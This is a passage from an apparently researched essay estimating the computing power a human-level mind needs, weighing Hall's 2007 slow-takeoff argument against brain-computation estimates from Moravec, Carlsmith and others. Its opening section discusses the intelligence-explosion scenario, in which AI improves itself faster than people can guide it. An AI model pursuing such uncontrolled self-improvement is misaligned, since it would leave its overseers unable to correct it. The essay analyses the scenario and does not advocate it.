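# Could Early Human-Level AI Run on Existing Hardware? Computing Power, Cost and Real-Time Speed

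## The question, the terms and Hall's 2007 argument

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) estimated that hardware able to run a human-level AI already existed, but only as the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers. Hall added that if someone paid for an AI to use one of them full time, "it would only approximate a normal human intelligence".

The claim is part of a wider question about how much computing a mind of roughly human ability needs and which machines can supply it. The answer affects how many such minds could exist soon after the first, what each would cost per hour, and whether it could keep up with a person in conversation. An AI that fits on an office computer could spread to a great many of them within days, while one that needs all of a national laboratory's largest machine could run on perhaps nine others.

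Hall's estimate comes in a closing passage on implications, after nine pages about whether a machine can keep improving itself without limit. Hall offers it as a personal best guess and gives no arithmetic. It is still a good starting point because it connects hardware, money, software and time in a few sentences.

### What Hall was arguing against

Hall wanted to calm the fear that an AI might improve itself so quickly that people would have no time to guide it. He named two writers who had voiced it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), foresaw machines of greater-than-human intelligence creating still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge took the core of the idea from I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine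 that outdid people at every such activity would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it might take "days rather than years". One of his reasons was that software is easy to copy. Once the first artificial mind exists, making another costs next to nothing, so such minds could soon be very numerous. He added that this requires enough hardware to hold the copies.

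Vinge expected that condition to hold. He thought writing the software would involve so many false starts that computers would be well past the power of the brain before any machine became self-aware. If so, hardware would be plentiful by the time the software worked, whereas Hall described a world in which it was very scarce.

### The premises

Hall's case comes down to seven statements.

1. Hardware able to run a human-level AI exists, but only as the top ten or so supercomputers.
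2. Those machines cost millions of dollars each, and other work already has a claim on their time.
3. One of them, wholly given over to an AI, would only approximate a normal human.
4. The software does not exist.
5. Even with a complete theory of the mind, which nobody has, turning it into software would take years, and the early versions would be incomplete and buggy.
6. Mature, highly optimised software might run a human equivalent in real time on 10 to 100 trillion operations per second. Early versions will not.
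7. Learning takes years. People need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, AI programming included.

Hall's view of who makes discoveries connects these statements to a slow takeoff. He estimated that research science takes an IQ of about 140, and that only about one person in a hundred becomes a scientist or an engineer. An AI of average human ability would no more redesign itself than an average person would. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Even a single brilliant AI might not be enough, since individuals settle into habits of thought that only a wider community can correct. Unlimited self-improvement would therefore need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Missing software, bugs and slow learning delay the development of AIs that capable, and scarce, expensive hardware makes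 it harder to form a community of them.

Hall knew this scarcity would be temporary. Earlier in the same paper he predicts from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on machinery of the same cost and could read a book in a second. Premises about supercomputers therefore concern the first years of human-level AI, and they matter most if the software arrives while suitable machines are still rare.

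Hall had drawn a more alarming conclusion from the same hardware a year earlier. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), published that March, he estimated that a human-equivalent machine would need between 10 and 10,000 trillion operations per second. He judged that a company with a million dollars to spend could already reach the low end of that range, adding, "We only need to know how to program it." He thought runaway AI would quite possibly be the first of the big dangers from new technology to strike. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), another short piece he wrote early that year, for The Futurist, also describes the hardware as available but expensive. The 2007 paper keeps the view that suitable machines exist but puts much more weight on everything else an AI would need.

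The machines Hall had in mind appear on TOP500's *June 2007* (2007) list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed at Linpack, a test of solving a very large set of linear equations. First place went to BlueGene/L, which IBM and the US nuclear security agency had developed for the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. It had 131,072 processor cores, drew 1.4 megawatts and reached 280.6 trillion operations per second. The tenth machine, in Germany, reached 56.5 trillion, and the top ten together totaled just under a thousand trillion. All ten exceeded the bottom of the range that Hall gave for mature software, and three exceeded the top.

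Hall's example, "Blue Gene", was a product line. Four of the ten machines belonged to it, and the slowest of these ran at 73 trillion operations per second. TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007* records that an expansion had raised the speed of the largest, BlueGene/L, to 478.2 trillion by November 2007, two months after Hall's paper appeared online.

Hall writes that humans have the processing power of "a thousand supercomputers" and still take years to learn. This fits badly with the rest of the passage, because it implies that one of the top ten supercomputers should fall far short of a person. Hall may have meant more ordinary supercomputers, or the brain's raw hardware rather than the useful work it does, but this is unclear from the paper.

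### Diahuman AI

The phrase "human-level" is imprecise, a problem Hall took up in "Kinds of Minds", a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He sorted possible AIs using Greek prefixes. Hypohuman AI falls below human ability. Epihuman AI is just above the range of individual people, and Hall's model for it is a thousand very bright people working on one project. Hyperhuman AI produces as much as the whole human race. Between hypohuman and epihuman is *diahuman* AI, from the Greek for "through" or "across". Its abilities are crossing the human range, with some above it and some below.

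Hall thought it misleading to call this stage "human-equivalent", though he admitted the term was tempting. Machines had already passed the human range at chess but had not yet reached it at reading and writing. Because they pass people in one ability at a time, there may never be a day when a machine and a person are equals. "Diahuman" therefore refers primarily to a phase in the development of AI, and only by extension to a particular system. The phase has no sharp boundaries, because human limits are fuzzy and it is hard to say which abilities matter for the comparison. Hall believed that AI was entering the early part of the phase in 2007, reasoning that some people also learn poorly and do well only at simple jobs they have been trained for. He associated the core of the phase with machines that learn for themselves, and its later part with machines that also decide what they need to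 learn.

Such uneven ability is now called "jagged". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply the term to systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but had trouble counting the objects in an image. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. By that definition, AGI arrives only when the last few abilities reach human level, late in Hall's diahuman phase or after it.

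A hardware estimate still needs a fixed target, and Hall's own paper uses "a human equivalent" when it gives numbers. Here, a human-equivalent mind is a system that does the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as a person, whether or not it works like a brain.

### Brains

The human brain is the one known machine that does all of this, so many estimates start from its parts. *Neurons* are its signalling cells, and *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* notes that their electrical excitability sets them apart. When signals from other neurons push a neuron's voltage past a threshold, it fires a *spike*, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels along its output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at *synapses*, junctions that pass the signal on more or less strongly. Brains learn largely by changing the strengths of these synapses.

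Nobody knows exactly how many neurons and synapses the human brain has. The usual figure for neurons is 86 billion, which Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced to a study of four male brains. A second team used the same technique on five female brains and found an average of 67 billion. Goriely argues that the two studies support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. As a rule of thumb, *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the number of synapses by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halving the result because every synapse belongs to two neurons. Hall allowed for up to 10,000 connections per neuron and up to 100 spikes a second. In the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a post drawn from *Beyond AI*, he multiplied such figures to produce a scale of processing-power estimates for brains and machines.

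### Machines

The usual measure of computing power is *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, in a format that can handle very large and very small values. Because the totals are so big, people write them as powers of ten. A teraFLOP/s is 10<sup>12</sup> (a trillion) operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10<sup>15</sup> and an exaFLOP/s is 10<sup>18</sup>. Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10<sup>16</sup> is a hundred times 10<sup>14</sup>. Hall's range for mature software is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

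Hall used the unit "teraops", trillions of operations per second, without saying what kind of operation he meant. In a later Foresight Institute post, *Early retirement*, he derived the same range from an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had counted computer instructions. An instruction and a floating-point operation are different amounts of work, but the difference seldom matters much for estimates that are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

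Most large AI systems now run on *accelerators*, chips that do many arithmetic operations at once. The best known is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally designed for computer graphics. An accelerator's *memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. If the bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives. A *cluster* is a set of accelerators joined by a fast network into one machine.

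Today these chips mostly run neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that loosely resemble neurons. The strength of each connection is a stored number called a *weight*. Weights make up nearly all of a model's *parameters*, the numbers it has learned from data. A language model is a neural network that processes and generates text in *tokens*, units that are often a word or part of a word. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the *active parameters*, for any given token.

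In *training*, developers run enormous numbers of examples through the model and repeatedly adjust its parameters, or weights, to reduce its mistakes. *Running* the model, which engineers call inference, means applying the finished weights to new input. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the computing power needed to run a model is a rate, measured in FLOP/s, that must be sustained for as long as the model works. The two requirements can be very different. As of July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A machine at the top of Hall's range, doing 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, would need nearly 160,000 years to do that much arithmetic, but this doesn't settle whether it could run a finished model.

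### Operations, speed, price and software

"Does the hardware exist?" can mean at least four things, and Hall's premises move between them quickly.

"Run on existing hardware" can mean that some existing machine does enough operations per second. Hall uses this sense in his remark about the top ten. Checking it takes only two numbers, the operations per second that the mind requires and the operations per second that the machine can do.

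A computer can perform enough operations per second and still run too slowly, because many steps of a computation have to wait for earlier ones and data takes time to travel between chips. *Real time* means as fast as the world or a human partner requires. For a simulated brain, it means one second of brain activity per second of clock time. The *slowdown factor* is clock time divided by simulated time, so at a factor of 100, one second of brain activity takes 100 seconds to compute. A builder could also give up speed to use weaker hardware. Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, a human equivalent of this kind that would be "literally slow".

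Price is a separate measure from computing power and speed. Companies that run language models save money by *batching*, or serving many users or copies at once so that they share each reading of the weights from memory. Large batches make each token cheaper, but each user may wait longer for it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off mathematically, accounting for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delays. For several popular models, it calculates the fastest stream of tokens available at each cost per token. Speed and price figures for an AI are therefore incomplete unless they are given together.

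Prices also change while the requirement stays the same. *HEPP* mentions a $30 million Blue Gene rated at more than 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. By the time of the *Early retirement* post, Hall put the price of a complete system built on graphics chips at about $2,500 per trillion operations per second. At that price, his requirement of 10 to 100 trillion operations per second would cost between $25,000 and $250,000, "in the range of cars to houses".

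Software determines how many operations a mind needs, which is why Hall gave a figure for mature code and none for early code. In the same post, he guessed that programmers could already make a machine do most of the things a person does, given a large enough effort on each. He considered it much harder to build a machine that learns to do them by itself and forms new concepts along the way, and he believed this kind of learning required the brain's extravagant computing power.

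## Estimating the brain's computation

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power in two ways. Some work out how much computing power a computer needs to do the same task as a small part of the brain, then scale that up to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between neurons and assign each signal a number of operations. Hall tried both, and his estimates differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Later estimates disagree even more, mostly because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to reproduce.

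### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina as his sample. This thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye is part of the brain, and robot builders had already written programs that do similar work. About a million nerve fibres lead from it to the rest of the brain. In Moravec's account, each fibre carries the result for one small patch of the image: a difference in brightness either across the patch (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina gets through about ten images a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. The sum is therefore:

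10<sup>6</sup> patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

A brain has about 100,000 times the volume of a retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10<sup>5</sup> and got 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. In a later version, which Hall quotes in the Foresight Institute post *Early retirement*, Moravec compared weights instead. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of circuitry in the retina, and he rounded the result to the same 10<sup>14</sup>.

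Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. A general-purpose computer would need to run about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second to process chess moves as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with that efficiency. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

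Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It therefore depends on someone finding programs as good for language and planning as the ones robot builders had found for detecting edges in images.

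Hall had three objections to the scaling. The retina is probably highly optimised for its task, it doesn't learn, and, unlike the brain, it doesn't consist mainly of bundles of wiring. Better optimisation and less wiring should let a gram of retina compute more than a gram of brain, which would make 10<sup>14</sup> too high. Hall therefore called the figure "a reasonable upper bound" and divided it by ten to get the lower end of his range, 10 to 100 trillion operations per second. He gave no calculation to support the factor of ten. However, if learning takes extra computation, as Hall himself believed, then tissue that learns should need more of it per gram, which is a reason to raise the estimate.

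*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough review of such estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He pointed out that Moravec's sum leaves out much of what the retina does, including anticipating motion, signalling the absence of an expected flash, adapting to changes in light and suppressing vision while the eye jumps.

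Carlsmith also examined neural networks that other researchers had trained to predict the spikes of retinal cells. He estimated that the networks needed 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per output cell, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second. For a million output cells, that comes to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the retina alone.

The choice of scaling factor matters almost as much. The brain has 4,000 to 100,000 times the mass of the retina, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who later studied brain emulation with Bostrom, told Moravec that he preferred to scale by neurons because the two tissues differ in structure. Moravec argued for mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Across all these ratios, Carlsmith found that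 Moravec's retina estimate implies 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, while the neural network estimates imply 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.

He gave the higher figures little weight because predicting exact spike trains differs from finding edges, and the size of the networks partly reflects their designers' choices. One of these networks needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a 50-by-50-pixel image. An image-recognition network can classify larger colour images ten times a second using about half as much computation.

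### Counting signals at synapses

For his other calculation, Hall set aside what the brain does and counted its connections. In the Foresight Institute post *HEPP*, short for "human equivalent processing power", he multiplied upper limits for the number of neurons, the connections on each and their firing rate:

10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 10<sup>4</sup> connections × 10<sup>2</sup> firings per second = 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

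Hall reduced this estimate to 10<sup>16</sup>, partly because the inputs were maximums and partly because the brain, like other organs, doesn't run at full capacity all the time.

He then set three benchmarks, named after people who disagreed about how much computing a machine would need:

- **Kurzweil, 10<sup>16</sup>.** The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected that engineers would have to simulate the brain at the level of neurons and copy its circuits. Hall treated this as the conservative case, "with every advance made the hard way".
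- **Moravec, 10<sup>13.5</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>.** Moravec's books gave 10<sup>13</sup> and later 10<sup>14</sup>, and Hall averaged the exponents.
- **Minsky, 10<sup>11</sup>.** Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, kept insisting that existing computers were fast enough. Hall used the power of a top-end personal computer of 2007.

Minsky's benchmark is a claim about software, since it is based on what computers could do at the time, not on measurements of the brain. Hall's best guess was the Moravec level. The Minsky, Moravec and Kurzweil benchmarks span a factor of 100,000. Hall took Moore's law to mean that computing at a given price grows about 300-fold per decade, so the choice between Minsky's and Kurzweil's benchmarks shifts when the hardware becomes affordable by 20 years.

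Kurzweil's estimates vary too. In 1999, according to Carlsmith, Kurzweil multiplied 10<sup>14</sup> connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. In 2005 he derived one estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> from software that imitates the way people locate sounds, and another of 10<sup>15</sup> from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain involved in movement. The simulation used 10<sup>8</sup> calculations a second for 10<sup>4</sup> neurons, and Kurzweil applied the same rate per neuron to the whole brain. He also gave an upper bound of 10<sup>19</sup> for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for every signal at a synapse.

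The firing rate is the weakest input in Hall's multiplication. Neurons can fire 100 times a second, but on average they fire far less often, because spikes use energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 energy budget by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. At 1.8 spikes per neuron per second, spiking would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body does. Hall's cut from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> implies an average of ten spikes a second, which is still high by this estimate.

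Many other writers have done the same multiplication and got answers from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith noted that the estimates differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use. Their rough agreement is therefore poor evidence that the method works, because they all depend on counting synaptic signals and would all be wrong if that approach were wrong.

### Carlsmith's mechanistic sum

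Carlsmith's preferred method, which he calls mechanistic, improves on this count. It estimates the computation needed to model each cell well enough to send the right signals to other cells. The model can leave out whatever else happens inside the cell, since that affects behaviour only by changing those signals.

He began with synapses. Most of the figures he found put 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on each neuron, and he settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second:

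10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>4</sup> synapses each = 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses

× 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events per second

× 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

The low figure of one FLOP per event comes from a very simple model. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can represent this with one addition. In reality, the effect builds up and fades as channels in the cell's membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that process, and Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers it with some room for other complications.

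A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are at least a thousand times scarcer than synapses, so this might look like a minor cost. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. Carlsmith considered three neuron models of increasing realism:

- The simple unit used in many artificial neural networks takes about one FLOP per update. With an update every 10 milliseconds, 10<sup>11</sup> of them need 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.
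- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. The total is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond. The total is about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Learning is the third part of the estimate, and Carlsmith again allowed up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for it. Adding the three parts would give roughly 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thought such precision was misleading and kept the range at 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>.

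By his own account, Carlsmith did not analyse the three parts independently, so the match between them is not confirmation. He started from one FLOP per synaptic event and then checked what 10 or 100 times that amount would cover.

The range also depends heavily on counting only the spikes that arrive at synapses. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per synapse per step, simulating 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so the low end of this estimate is as high as the top of Carlsmith's range.

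### Dendrites, learning, glia and precision

The largest dispute about individual neurons concerns dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and in one set of recordings from live animals these occurred five to ten times as often as spikes at the cell body. A neuron might therefore do a good deal of computing before it fires, whereas simple models just add up all the inputs at the cell body.

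Carlsmith's best evidence for a high estimate is a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. A good match required a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith estimates needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. One such network for every neuron in the brain would need 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that type of receptor.

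This is a reason to take high estimates seriously, but there are also reasons to doubt the total. The researchers thought a smaller network might do the same job. They also aimed to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Finally, a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it.

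Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why dendrites may add little computation. In a simple model with 1,000 inputs, a neuron performs 1,000 additions and then one more complicated step, which Carlsmith counted as 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own complicated step, and the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, and even at that limit the total grows only about elevenfold.

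Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in the argument. The comparison is between dendrites and a model that already uses one FLOP for every input at every time step. His own estimate is much smaller because it counts only the inputs that receive a spike. If a computer had to update 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron at every step, his total could grow by a similar factor.

The computation needed for learning is about as uncertain, since neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. The simplest rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train most neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Some slower changes should add little computation because they are rare. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines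 on dendrites disappeared and formed over two weeks. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. Ion channels far outnumber synapses, so adjusting them could take much more computation.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may contribute to its computation as well as keeping neurons healthy. In zebrafish, one type of glial cell accumulates evidence that the animal's actions aren't working and triggers a change in behaviour. But glia probably don't add much to the total. Better counts have cut the estimate from ten glial cells per neuron to about one, so modelling each in as much detail as a neuron would less than double the computation required. Each glial cell also seems to use only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Their many connections may offset this, since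 by one estimate a single human glial cell of the most relevant type serves roughly two million synapses.

The hardware needed also depends on the precision of each operation. A standard floating-point number uses 32 bits, but studies suggest that a synapse's strength holds about five bits or fewer, and a neuron's voltage six or seven. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit operations would be enough. Lower precision would make the requirement easier to meet, since chips built for it can usually do many more operations per second.

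All these disputes could raise the estimate, but Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing overall. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. One study suggests that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A computer doesn't have this noise, so it might be able to model a group of neurons without modeling each one, as Moravec had assumed. If so, less than 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s could be enough.

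### Vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith tested the mechanistic range against three other methods. One of these, the *functional* method, is Moravec's. Carlsmith applied it to the retina and to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image-recognition network of the time, used 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to match that rate.

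To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to match people fully. In his lowest case, a tenth of the visual cortex, or 0.1 to 1 per cent of the brain's neurons, does comparable work, and the network needs ten times the computing. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. His middle case gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>, and his highest 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

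The results fit the mechanistic range well, but Carlsmith admits that he made up the crucial numbers. The visual cortex also handles movement, prediction and learning, so he questions whether it makes sense to say what share of it an image classifier replaces.

The *limit* method looks for a ceiling in physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends on temperature. At the temperature of the brain it is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

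20 ÷ (3 × 10<sup>-21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits erased per second

If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP for each bit it erases, 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is enough. That assumption could fail because a machine can, in theory, compute without erasing information, in which case Landauer's principle sets no limit on its work. Most of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith doubted that the brain does this to any great extent, because its parts are warm, noisy and wasteful. A single spike in the cortex releases over ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. The upper bound is therefore plausible, but it depends as much on what biologists know about neurons as on a law of physics.

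The *communication* method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated this rate and assumed that the brain balances communication and arithmetic as supercomputers do, which gave about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain communicates less than a single V100, a graphics chip with about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. By the same reasoning, the brain would need no more arithmetic than the chip. Carlsmith put little weight on either result. Evolution and chip designers work under different constraints, so they may well balance communication and arithmetic differently.

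### Enough and required

After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough for a machine to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent.

The brain is a single working example, so studying it can show that some amount of computing is enough to match it, but cannot easily show that this much is required, since a cleverer program might need less. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explained the difference with a bridge. If the only brick bridge you can study contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer. A successful AI running on 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s would therefore be consistent with Carlsmith's conclusion.

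It is hard to name the computing power "equivalent" to a brain because the amount depends on whether the computer has to do the same tasks as the brain or simulate its parts in detail. Similarly, the number of bricks needed to replace a steel bridge depends on whether the new bridge has to carry the same traffic or copy the old one girder by girder.

Carlsmith's judgement is also tentative. "More likely than not" is consistent with an almost 50% chance that 10<sup>15</sup> is too little. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumed that a machine's memory and internal connections could keep up with its arithmetic, but in real machines they often can't.

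His central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is ten times the top of Hall's range for mature software and slightly more than the combined speed of the ten fastest supercomputers of June 2007. If a mind needs that much, none of the machines Hall was considering could have run one in real time. The three fastest did have enough raw computing speed to meet Moravec's lower estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>.

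### Copying a brain

Some researchers want to reproduce a brain itself. In *whole brain emulation*, they would scan a brain in fine detail and simulate it closely enough for the simulation to behave as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of this in a 2008 report, and the answer depends on how much detail the simulation has to include:

- About 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, which tracks when each neuron fires and how strongly it affects others.
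- About 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s for electrophysiology, which adds the electrical behaviour of the different parts of each cell.
- About 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of the chemicals inside them.

Carlsmith reports that their full list is wider, running from 10<sup>15</sup> for a model that treats neurons as populations to 10<sup>43</sup> for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

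The individual figures are rough as well. Carlsmith noticed that the 10<sup>18</sup> estimate for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the list. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 steps a second, that method gives 10<sup>19</sup>.

Copying a brain takes more computation than matching its performance because the copy has to reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as its results. The V100 chip shows how large the difference can be. It has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors (tiny switches) and runs at about 10<sup>9</sup> cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that imitating it takes 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip delivers only about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

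One group of programmers met the same problem when they simulated the individual transistors of the 6502, a simple processor that ran at about a million cycles a second. On a computer with a clock about a thousand times as fast, the simulated chip ran at only about a thousand cycles a second.

Counting synapses could overstate the brain's requirements in the same way, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody understands the brain the way engineers understand a V100. Emulation takes more computing power than Moravec's approach, but a copy that includes every detail that matters should work even if its builders can't explain why. Moravec's machine needs programs that nobody has discovered yet.

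### The estimates compared

The table gives the main brain-based estimates in operations per second, whichever kind of operation each author counted.

| Estimate | Starting point | Operations per second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky benchmark, set by Hall | A top-end PC of 2007 | 10<sup>11</sup> | Involves no measurement of the brain |
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by size | 10<sup>14</sup> | The retina may not be typical of the brain |
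| Hall, mature software | Moravec's figure, cut by up to ten | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> | No calculation behind the cut |
| Kurzweil benchmark, set by Hall | Neurons × connections × firing rate | 10<sup>16</sup> | Firing rate probably too high |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | Synaptic events, firing and learning | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Unknown level of necessary detail |
| Carlsmith, functional | Image recognition and the visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Guessed share of the cortex |
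| AI Impacts, communication | Rate of signals between neurons | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Brains may not be balanced like supercomputers |
| Carlsmith, limit | Energy use and Landauer's principle | At most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Assumes one FLOP per erased bit is enough |
| Carlsmith, overall | All four methods | 10<sup>15</sup> more likely than not enough | A personal judgement |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation at three levels of detail | 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> | Nobody knows which level is needed |

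## How much computation today's AI models use to run

A language model's computation is easier to measure than a brain's because engineers know every operation the model performs. Multiplying the operations per token by the tokens produced per second gives a figure in FLOP/s that can be compared with the brain estimates. A large model producing text far faster than anyone can talk uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> for the brain.

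### Two operations per parameter

A running neural network mostly multiplies incoming numbers by weights and adds up the products. Each weight therefore accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for writing code, explains. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) credits the resulting rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues:

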